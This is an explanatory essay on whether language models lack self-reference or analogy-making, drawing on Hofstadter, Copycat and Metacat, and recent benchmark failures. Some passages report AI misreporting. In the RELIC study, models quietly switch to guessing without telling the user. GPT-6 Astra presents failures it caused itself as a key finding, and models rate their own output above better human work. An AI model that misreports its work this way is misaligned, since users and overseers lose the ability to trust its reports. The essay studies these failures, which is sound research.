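# Whether Current Language Models Lack Self-Reference or Analogy-Making, and What Their Reasoning Failures Show

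## The question and its key terms

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. One proposed explanation draws on an old idea that general intelligence needs both the ability to make analogies and the ability to refer to oneself. On this view, language models can make analogies but cannot refer to themselves in whatever sense general intelligence requires.

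### An exchange in September 2026

The idea came up in an argument that began on 1 September 2026 with *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post by Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson recalled that in their youth he and many others took from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the thesis that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference and "strange loops", Hofstadter's term for systems of levels in which moving through the levels leads back to the start. Machines now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and Aaronson observed that nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training.

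He made two exceptions. Developers give a model instructions about its role and identity, but he thinks intelligent behaviour does not need them. A model also takes in its own output as it writes, which he dismissed as "just dynamical feedback". Models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem, but in his account that ability came automatically with the ability to discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics, much as a general-purpose computer can run programs on their own code without anyone having designed it to. He therefore proposed abandoning, with respect, the idea that convincing conversational intelligence needs explicit self-reference, as scientists had abandoned geocentrism and phlogiston.

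On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a reader answered that the burial was premature. The models have huge blind spots alongside their achievements (the example was a machine proof that the model supposedly could not explain). They are also good at analogy, which was Hofstadter's other big idea about the mind. Perhaps, then, intelligence needs both, and self-reference is the missing part. The reader put this forward as a possibility and no more. Spelled out, the argument runs:

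1. Language models do very well at many hard tasks and have large blind spots elsewhere.
2. General intelligence requires both analogy-making and self-reference.
3. Language models can make analogies.
4. Language models lack self-reference.
5. The lack of self-reference produces the blind spots.

Conclusion: self-reference is what current models still need for general intelligence, and their reasoning failures are symptoms of its absence.

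Most of these claims are empirical. Researchers can test whether models have blind spots, whether they make analogies and, once self-reference is defined, whether they lack it. Premise 5 is also empirical, but it is much harder to establish because it is a claim about causes. Researchers would have to show that the failures occur mainly on tasks that need self-reference, or that they decrease when a model gets more of it. Premise 2 depends partly on how we define general intelligence, but a system that clearly had general intelligence and clearly lacked self-reference would disprove it.

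Blind spots suggest that something is missing, but they do not show that it is self-reference. The same five-line argument could be written with "memory" or "practice" in its place, so the case rests on independent evidence for premises 4 and 5.

Aaronson's post does not settle the matter either, because he and his critic are partly talking about different things. He writes about what engineers had to build in, while the reply is about what the finished systems can do. These models learned English grammar without anyone programming it into them. If they also learned some form of self-reference in training, the old thesis could still be true despite Aaronson's observation. He conceded that a follower of Hofstadter could say that a strange loop emerges unplanned, but he doubted that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find that a useful way to think about language models.

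In a comment under the post, Alexis Hunt said that the relevant kind of self-reference is the ability to reason about one's own thinking, and was not convinced that the models lack it. Another commenter objected that Hofstadter had wanted self-reference to explain consciousness, not intelligence, a question that Aaronson had explicitly left open.

### How a language model produces text

Whether a model's feedback loop amounts to self-reference depends on what the loop carries. The model's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has two steps, which *TokenGate* (2026) sets out in notation. An "attention" step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network works on each position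 separately. Each step adds its result to that position's list. The model uses the final layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Besides the words themselves, a language model keeps intermediate results from every layer for each earlier position, and later steps use them. A model partway through an answer can therefore draw on more than an outside reader of the same words can, which leaves room, at least in principle, for knowledge of itself that the reader lacks.

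Training sets the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass a computer's check.

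Within a single pass, activity runs one way, from the shallow layers to the deep ones. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates a possible consequence with the example of Fred, who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, gave him advice on footwear for a river bank. When asked next whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Researchers had found that in a smaller model, the shallow layers leave "bank" ambiguous and the deep layers settle on the river, so the shallow layers can't use that meaning when they process the following words. Newer models are much less likely to make this mistake, but activity within a pass still runs one way.

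Chain of thought is the usual way around this limit. The model writes intermediate text before it answers, so a conclusion reached in its deep layers becomes text that its first layers can process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chose the coffee bean.

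However, a model may not use what it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3, in its thinking mode, to pick a number and reply to guesses with "higher" or "lower". It picked 42 in its chain of thought but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

This loop alone is not self-reference as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define it in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Their definition requires a system to contain a description or representation of its own structure, state or rules. They agree with Aaronson that plain iteration does not count. Next year's rabbit population depends on this year's, but that does not make it self-referential. Similarly, a paragraph about coffee beans does not describe the model that wrote it. But the loop can carry such a description. When a model writes that its third step was wrong, the text is about the model's own work, and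 the next pass can act on it. A diagram of the model's architecture cannot show whether such remarks are accurate or whether they change anything.

### Analogy-making

Analogy-making means carrying a pattern of relations from one situation to another with different surface features. For example, customers waiting in a bakery and aircraft circling over an airport both arrive faster than a single till or runway can handle them. Someone who sees this can adapt the bakery's remedy, a second till, and propose a second runway. The same bakery, empty at closing time, looks much more like the busy bakery than the airport does, but it has no queue, so comparing the two doesn't help solve the airport's problem. Any test of analogy has to distinguish shared relations from surface resemblance.

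### Five things called self-reference

"Self-reference" takes longer to pin down, because people use the word for at least five different things.

Talking about oneself is the least demanding of them. A museum recording that begins "I am your audio guide, and I last forty minutes" talks about itself truthfully but can do nothing else described below. Language models talk about themselves fluently, but this is not impressive in itself. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

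Formal self-reference is a property of sentences and programs that refer to, or can obtain, their own text. A chain letter has it ("copy this letter and send it to ten friends"). So does "This sentence contains seven words", an example from Zhang and colleagues. That sentence contains five words, so a sentence can refer to itself and be wrong. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a template of itself as data and fills the template with a copy of the template. A quine does not predict or notice anything, and a language model that writes one on request does not become a quine. A quine can reproduce its whole text, but a model's weights are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models have access to their weights.

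Self-prediction means correctly saying what one would do in a given case without doing it. For example, a man might keep no biscuits in the house because he predicts he would finish the packet by evening. He may know this through introspection or from having finished many packets before. In the second case, his wife could predict it just as well if she had seen him do it.

Introspection excludes that second route. It means reporting one's own internal states by privileged access, that is, using information about oneself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Someone who sits in silence, sure they know an actress's name but unable to recall it, seems to have such information, but may not. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research in which people made up explanations of their own behaviour, and in which apparent insight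 into one's own memory could rest on familiarity alone.

For introspection in the strong sense, they also require second-order computation, meaning that the system must represent its own states as states and not merely use them. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model uses its internal states for everything it does. For example, it computes from those states whether a film review is friendly, and nobody calls that introspection. Accurate reports about internal states are not enough either. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside the network grew too large. The rule could be right nearly every time, and its reports could be directly caused by what happens inside the network, without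 it representing the network's states as states.

The gap between self-prediction and strong introspection is therefore wider than the biscuit example suggests. A model might predict its own answer by running the processing that would produce it. This access is privileged because an outsider could not do the same, but Singh and colleagues note that it still fails the second-order condition. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as hidden reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning its way of responding to inputs, and finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. Treating that result as evidence of strong introspection would confuse the two definitions.

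Self-monitoring is tracking one's own errors, uncertainty and progress, and changing course accordingly. Someone who says "turn left, sorry, right" is monitoring their own speech. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises a standard account of how people do this, in which the brain predicts how the intended words should sound, compares the prediction with what the person hears, and treats a mismatch as a sign of error. A car's cruise control does something similar in a crude way when it senses the speed dropping on a hill and opens the throttle, though it cannot describe itself. Conversely, a proofreader can accurately report that she is exhausted and still keep missing her own typing errors.

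A similar split may exist in language models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) counts it as one ability when a model accurately describes behaviours it has learned, without explicit examples of such descriptions. It also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, could not detect the length of its own reasoning. These are separate pieces of research rather than a controlled comparison, but they suggest that success at self-description is a poor guide to self-monitoring.

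Premise 4, that language models lack self-reference, is therefore several claims, and some may be true while others are false. It is false if self-reference means talking about oneself. On abilities closer to the other senses, Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments from 2022 to 2026 and rated models' knowledge of their own capabilities as partial, their prediction of their own behaviour as weak and their detection of their own errors as unreliable. Premise 5 is also more believable for some senses than for others. A model that cannot keep track of its own progress might well lose its place in a long calculation, but it is much harder to see why being unable to print its own weights would make a model get a calculation wrong.

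## Failures seen in models that do well elsewhere

The strongest models of late 2026 solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, resolving one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that other mathematicians have begun to verify it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark with problems up to research level.

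### The Navier–Stokes example

The Hacker News reader who defended self-reference used one of these successes to illustrate a blind spot. The reader wrote that an AI had solved Navier–Stokes but could not explain the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth outside force acting on it, can develop a singularity, meaning that speeds in it grow without limit within a finite time. An internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the argument while running as a large team of agents that exchanged messages, with about 10,000 in the successful group. OpenAI's staff gave groups different versions of the problem and passed useful results between them. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra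 then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. OpenAI released the Lean proof together with a written one.

The example fails because OpenAI does not report that anyone asked a model to explain the Lean proof, so there is no recorded failure. The system that found the proof had also written out the argument in ordinary mathematical language before any Lean version existed.

Hansen's later paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), comes close to the reader's complaint. He argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the written proof would not explain the Lean proof after all. But he traces such mismatches to ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a translator can misread without lacking self-knowledge. The Lean proof is valid either way, because the computer checked it rather than the prose. Even if a model did fail to explain its own Lean proof,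 someone would have to compare that with its explanations of other people's proofs, because a model that does badly at both may just be bad at explaining Lean.

### Jaggedness and five ways to explain a failure

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, describes the uneven abilities of language models in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. Skill at one task often predicts skill at a similar task in people, but often doesn't in language models. A model may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with an equivalent one. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller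 ones still count. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

At least five explanations could apply to a failure of this sort:

- Analogy: the model doesn't see that the problem has the same structure as problems it can solve, or it follows a surface resemblance to the wrong ones.
- Self-monitoring: the model doesn't notice that its work is going wrong.
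- Memory: the model loses track of information it needs, or can't find it in a long text.
- Effort: the model could solve the problem but stops too soon.
- Training data: the model has practised too little on such problems, or has picked up a habit from other problems that misleads it here.

The kiwi problem is only a few lines long, so memory is an unlikely cause of the failure. The other four causes remain possible. For instance, a model trained on thousands of school problems in which every number matters might subtract the five small kiwis because that training taught it to use every number, and a model that checked its work might catch the mistake.

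Mitchell thinks the trouble is training on language alone. She writes that people are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about what happens, while a language model has no conception of itself as a self. This last point is close to premise 4 of the argument, but it is only one of the differences she lists, and her essay includes no experiment that separates its effect from those of the others.

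She also gives a reason to think some of the unevenness is only apparent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones in training. If a model owes its high scores partly to memorised answers, its failures on easy problems are less surprising. But memorisation can't explain proofs of open problems, which had no published answers.

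### Alice's brother

In the best-known of the easy problems, which a child can do, Alice has a given number of brothers and a given number of sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions that differed only in the numbers, all seven or lower, and repeated each version at least 30 times. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered one version correctly nearly every time and another almost never.

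The control questions rule out a failure of self-reference as the explanation, even though a wrong answer that leaves Alice out can look like one. One control keeps the same family and asks how many girls there are in total, which also requires adding Alice to her sisters and has the same answer. Others ask how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. The models solved all of these reliably, whatever the numbers of brothers and sisters.

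Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to detect that the versions shared one structure. If they are right, the models failed at one of the easiest forms of analogy, in which only the numbers change. That would count against the Hacker News argument that analogy is the part the models have. Training data is a strong alternative explanation. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from zero to strong performance after training on Alice problems, and the researchers suspect that such problems had leaked into the training of some larger models. Poor self-monitoring may also contribute, because the models gave confident, plausible-sounding explanations for wrong answers. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which put more effort into each problem, did better on average, but their success still varied widely with the numbers. Limited memory is an unlikely explanation,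 because the problem is only two sentences long.

Those reasoning models date from early 2025, so the study doesn't tell us whether models from late 2026 still stumble over Alice.

### Guessing when the work gets long

Some failures depend on how much work a task takes. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with invented grammars, each a list of replacement rules. For example, one rule might replace S with A followed by B, and others might replace A and B with pairs of further symbols, and so on until only words remain. The model receives the rules and a string of up to 50 words, and must determine whether the rules can produce that string. The researchers generated 200 grammars at random, so a model was extremely unlikely to have seen one before.

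This task is useful because theory predicts how much work it needs. A model that solves the problem in its chain of thought needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as *G* × *ℓ*<sup>1.7</sup>, where *G* is the number of rules and *ℓ* is the length of the string. Doubling the number of rules doubles this minimum, and doubling the length of the string more than triples it, so a model that is really solving the problem should write much more when the problem gets bigger.

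The eight models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which Petty and colleagues ran in April and May 2025. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but the accuracy of all eight fell to near chance on the larger grammars. Even the most advanced models wrote less reasoning as the problems got harder. In the reasoning the researchers could read, models switched from working through the rules to guessing from unreliable clues. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no can't tell that the model has changed its method.

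Lack of effort describes this behaviour well but doesn't explain it. One possible cause is training that favours short answers. Another is the demand on memory, because the model has to find the right rules among hundreds, in a different order from the one on the page. An inability to make analogies seems the least likely cause, since the models could already apply the method to small cases.

Self-monitoring is harder to judge. A model monitors itself badly if it gives up without detecting that it has done so. But a student who guesses on an exam question because she sees it would take three hours is monitoring herself rather well, and if the models did something similar, their failure was in not telling the user.

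### Knowing a method and not using it

Models sometimes have the ability a task needs but don't use it. The blog post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares, where the goal is to get from one arrangement to another in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution contained an impossible move, and pieces vanished and reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it optimal, though 15 moves are enough.

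The author then asked Claude in general terms how one would solve such a puzzle, before showing it the pieces. Claude named a suitable algorithm, wrote a program and found the 15-move solution, so it had the necessary knowledge. Earlier, it may not have recognised the puzzle as a case for that algorithm, which would be a failure of analogy, or it may not have noticed that its own moves were going wrong. Losing track of the pieces also looks like a memory problem, which the program avoided by storing the board. This is one person's informal test, but it shows that a small change in the question can determine whether a model looks incompetent.

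*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* looks for the same pattern by checking 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 models, and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud, for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science. On ill-structured problems, which leave the goal or the method unclear, success was associated with representing the problem in several ways and monitoring one's own thinking, but models fell back on rigid step-by-step work. People used more abstraction, while models tended to list surface details. Guidance that walked a model through the more successful patterns raised performance on complex problems by up to 26.7%.

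This study gives the most direct support in this section to the idea that weak self-monitoring causes reasoning failures, but the support is limited. Other things besides monitoring also correlated with success, and the guidance laid out a whole way of working, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from monitoring. The human habit of abstraction supports weak analogy-making as an explanation at least as much as weak self-monitoring. Training data could also explain the rigid style, if models were trained mostly on tidy problems that reward going straight through the steps. The guidance may also have made models work longer, in which case some of the gain could come from extra effort. These results neither support nor refute memory as an explanation.

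The gain from guidance also counts against the word "lack" in premise 4. The study concludes that models have latent abilities they fail to use unprompted. If self-monitoring is one of these, models already have it but need prompting to use it.

### Failures in real work

Puzzles don't show whether these failures matter in practice. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for human work, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks,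 such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. This looks like poor self-monitoring, because GPT-6 Astra did not trace a strange result back to its own decision. But the cause could also be ignorance. A new research assistant who had never seen a model hit its output limit might well make the same mistake, and in that case the remedy would be more examples in training.

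Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met its employee standard on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work on real tasks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

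A model that sticks with its first attempt may have missed the flaws, which is a failure of self-monitoring, or seen them and not made the effort to fix them. The finished work looks the same in both cases, but asking the model to criticise its draft would help to tell them apart. Recycled ideas suggest that the model relies too much on its training data or draws analogies only between similar subjects. A long research task also strains memory, and a model that has lost track of its early results will struggle to say which ones matter.

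In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?: Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar shortfall when they asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

### Which failures fade

Many of the puzzling failures seen in earlier models have gone away, although Mitchell writes that they "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if, based on the trend across models, a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened,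 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Newer models rarely miscount letters, and they no longer tend to overlook facts in the middle of long texts or drop a correct answer when a user challenges it.

Paid work shows a similar trend from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent's share has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although the newer models also had a better harness. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, still sees large gaps, but he says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that they no longer involve simple errors and have become harder to describe.

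The blog post with the sliding puzzle anticipated this answer and rejected it. Its author predicted that AI companies might fix the particular failures on the list, but said this would not be evidence of general ability, because models can learn any task if developers train them on it. In the author's view, the real weakness is an inability to handle novelty. The author is right that success on a published puzzle proves little, but also doubted whether this kind of architecture could handle any kind of novel reasoning. The Navier–Stokes proof is novel reasoning by any ordinary standard, and no one could have trained the system on the answer, so the easy failures of 2025 were a poor guide to what later systems could do.

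Failures that fade over time also weaken premise 5. If models stopped making a mistake after more training of the usual kind, the mistake did not show that they needed an ability that such training can't provide. A defender could reply that the training also taught them self-reference. That is possible, but it would need separate evidence, and it would mean that today's models no longer lack self-reference.

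Queen and Zou found that the effects that lasted or grew were mostly matters of preference and judgment. One of the three that grew was models' tendency to favour their own output when they act as judges. Epoch saw the same tendency in some of the strongest models available. We would expect a model with too little self-monitoring to miss the faults in its own work, and neither memory nor effort easily explains this failure, though training data might. A model writes in the way its training made likely, and if it judges by the same standard, it will rate its own work highly. It would then overrate the work of any similar model just as much, without recognising anything as its own.

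## Why analogy and self-reference are thought to be parts of intelligence

The Hacker News argument's ideas about analogy and self-reference both go back to Hofstadter. He thought that thinking consists of making analogies, but he used the strange loop, a form of self-reference, to explain why a thinker has an "I".

### Hofstadter's two theses

Hofstadter, in *Presidential Lectures*, complains that psychologists treat analogy as a special kind of reasoning, when to him it is "everything, or very nearly so". Nobody who recognises a chair has seen exactly that chair in exactly that light before, so the mind has to match it inexactly with a category built from earlier chairs. Hofstadter counts this matching as analogy-making, and a concept as a bundle of such matches. "Shadow" covers blocked light, but also the dry land behind a mountain range (a rain shadow) and the plight of a young swimmer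 whose mother swam in the Olympics. He sees no sharp line between conventional and inventive uses. Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013) quotes the same thesis from *Surfaces and Essences*, his book with Emmanuel Sander, that thought depends on concepts and concepts depend on analogies.

Roughly, a brain forms a strange loop when its picture of the world comes to include the brain itself, and that picture then helps to steer what the brain does. One of Hofstadter's illustrations is M. C. Escher's print of two hands, each drawing the other. When the science writer John Horgan asked him for a brief explanation in 2025, Hofstadter declined and referred him to two chapters of his book *I Am a Strange Loop*. But he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that the idea explains what "I" and consciousness are.

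That answer supports the reading that Hofstadter meant self-reference to explain only consciousness. Aaronson and many others took him to be explaining intelligence. In a 1995 passage quoted in *Metacat* (Marshall, 2002), Hofstadter says that brains seem to be conscious because they have concepts linked to all sorts of earlier experience, and because they monitor themselves, which allows a self-model to arise and gives the system "an enormous degree of self-control and open-endedness". Self-control and open-endedness affect how well a system thinks, so the consciousness-only reading is too narrow. But the common reading is too strong, because Hofstadter says only that brains gain a great deal from monitoring themselves, not that nothing can be intelligent without it.

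### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

Hofstadter's notion of analogy is so broad that premise 3 of the argument, that language models can make analogies, is almost automatically true. Any network that labels a new photograph "chair" would count as making an analogy. He concedes that his view may be overly ambitious and even somewhat wrong.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a narrower theory in 1983. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) calls it perhaps the best known in the field. The theory separates the attributes of things from the relations between them. An electron and a planet differ greatly in size, but in the schoolbook picture of the atom, the electron orbits a nucleus as the planet orbits the sun. Gentner calls a comparison an analogy when the two situations share relations but few attributes, a mere appearance match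 when they share attributes but few relations, and literal similarity when they share both.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) draws four principles from the theory. It compares an electric circuit to a subway tunnel, where passengers stand for electrons and a narrow barrier stands for a resistor.

- One-to-one mapping: each element has at most one partner on the other side. If the barrier stands for the resistor, it can't also stand for the battery.
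- Parallel connectivity: if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. In symbols, if *R*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) maps to *R*′(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), then *x*<sub>1</sub> maps to *y*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub>. "The barrier slows the passengers" matches "the resistor slows the electrons" only if barrier goes with resistor and passengers with electrons.
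- Systematicity: a connected system of matching relations is better than a few isolated matches.
- Inferential projection: the mapping should support new conclusions. Someone who knows that a barrier thins the crowd can infer that adding a resistor reduces the current.

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from 1989, implements Gentner's theory. It proposes pairings between two descriptions, discards those that break the one-to-one rule, and combines the rest into the best overall mapping. None of the theory's four principles refers to the system that does the mapping, so a program could satisfy them all without keeping any record of its own work. If Gentner is right about what analogy is, analogy does not depend on self-reference.

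Hofstadter and his colleagues objected that the engine separates finding the mapping from working out how to describe the situations, when the two processes belong together. The engine's makers defended their approach in *Analogy Just Looks Like* (1998). The dispute matters here because describing the situations is often the hard part. Someone who has already described the bakery and the airport as places where arrivals outpace service has very little left to do. If the first description may be wrong, the system also needs a way to detect this and start again, and self-monitoring could help with that.

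### Copycat and the letter with no successor

Hofstadter's side offered an alternative program called Copycat, which he developed with Melanie Mitchell from 1983. It solves puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, how would you change *ijk* in the same way?" Almost everyone answers *ijl*, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. This method fails for *xyz* because Copycat's alphabet stops at *z* and does not wrap round to *a*. The designers chose this rule to force the solver to look at the problem afresh.

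The program in Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project* has a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". The distances between them change during a run, and the closer two concepts are, the more easily one can "slip" into the other. The program builds its reading of the letters in a separate workspace, using small pieces of code called codelets that each do one small job, such as noting that *b* comes after *a*. It picks the next codelet to run by weighted random choice. A number from 0 to 100, called the temperature, measures how disorganised the current reading is. The program's choices are nearly random when the temperature is high, and it mostly keeps what it has built when the temperature is low.

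Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, follow one run on *xyz*:

1. The temperature starts at 100. The program knows only which letter is which, which letters are neighbours and which stand at the ends.
2. Codelets link neighbouring letters and pair *c* with *z*, because both are rightmost. The temperature falls to 76. The links activate the concept "successor", which makes further successors easier to find.
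3. The program groups *abc* and *xyz* as runs that climb the alphabet from left to right. It forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". Everything fits, and the temperature drops almost to zero.
4. The rule fails, because *z* has no successor. The temperature jumps back to 100, so existing structures break more easily. The trouble with *z* activates the concept "last in the alphabet", which activates "first in the alphabet".
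5. Codelets pair *a*, the first letter, with *z*, the last. This pairing makes "leftmost" slip to "rightmost". The program begins to read *xyz* backwards, as a run that descends from *z*, and the temperature falls again.
6. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*.

This answer is elegant because it treats *xyz* as the mirror image of *abc*, with *abc* starting at the first letter of the alphabet and *xyz* ending at the last. But Copycat rarely produces it. On most runs, the program never pairs *a* with *z* or soon drops the pairing, and it gives a more literal answer such as *xyd*.

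Copycat also wastes a lot of effort repeating the same failure. According to Marshall's doctoral thesis, *Metacat* (1999), which Hofstadter supervised, the program runs into the missing successor nine times per run on average, and sometimes twenty or thirty times. It breaks up its reading of the letters and then, with no memory of what it has tried, builds the same one again and fails in the same place. A person would usually notice the repetition after a few attempts and either give up or try something different.

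As a rough model, suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the obstacle. The average number of failures is then (1 − *p*)/*p*, so an average of nine failures means *p* is one in ten. About one run in eight would fail at least twenty times, which fits Marshall's description. A program that learned from its failures would do better, because its chances would improve with each one.

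### Metacat, which keeps a record of its attempts

*Beyond Copycat* (Marshall and Hofstadter, 1996) proposed a successor to Copycat that would monitor its own activity, and Marshall built it as Metacat. Metacat keeps a log of the important events in each run. In one run on *xyz*, the log summarized the work of 1,558 codelets in twelve events. With each event, the program stores the themes active at the time, which are the ideas behind its current interpretation of the problem. When it tries to find the letter after *z*, for example, the active theme is usually that letters in the same position correspond.

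Codelets then look for patterns in the log, as they do in the letters. As failures with similar themes accumulate, a codelet becomes more likely to detect the repetition. It then gives the theme a strongly negative value, which discourages the program from building anything based on it. Once "same position" has this negative value, the mirror-image reading becomes more likely, and the program may arrive at *wyz*. In *Metacat Home Page*, Marshall claims only that Metacat can often recognise such a cycle. In the run with twelve events, Metacat failed twice and then settled for *xyd*.

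Another of Marshall's examples shows how little self-monitoring achieves without a good idea. If *eqe* changes to *qeq*, what does *abbbc* change to? The two letters in *eqe* swap places, but *abbbc* has three different letters, so a swap makes no sense. Metacat first hit this problem at about step 1,100 and kept hitting it for some 3,000 more steps before a codelet detected the repetition. Three attempts to change direction failed. At step 5,933 it printed, in a chatty style that the user can turn off, "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try" and stopped. Metacat detected that it was stuck, which Copycat could not do, but it missed a good answer, *aaabccc*, which swaps the lengths of the groups instead of the letters, so that one, three, one becomes three, one, three.

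Metacat can also use its log to compare answers. Suppose that *rst* changes to *rsu*, and a solver again answers *wyz* for *xyz*. The answer is the same as before, but the analogy is weaker because *rst* is not at the beginning of the alphabet and so doesn't mirror *xyz*. Copycat can judge an answer only by the final temperature. Metacat stores the themes behind each answer, so it can report how the two differ. This is relevant to the Hacker News reader's complaint about a machine that finds a proof and can't explain it, because a solver that keeps no record of how it reached an answer has little to base an explanation on.

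### Is self-monitoring necessary or only useful?

The clearest case that good analogy-making needs self-monitoring comes from Copycat and Metacat, because anyone can see why Copycat gets stuck repeating itself and how Metacat uses self-monitoring to address the problem.

But this doesn't show that analogy-making requires self-monitoring. Copycat sometimes finds *wyz* with no memory of its attempts, so that analogy doesn't require such a memory. Copycat does monitor itself a little, though. Its temperature depends on how well its work is going, and when a rule fails, the temperature rises and the program becomes more likely to drop its first reading. Marshall calls this a very crude form of self-watching. So his comparison was between a program that monitors itself a little and one that does so much more. To find out whether analogy-making needs any self-monitoring, someone would have to fix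 Copycat's temperature, disable its response to failure, and see whether it ever found *wyz*.

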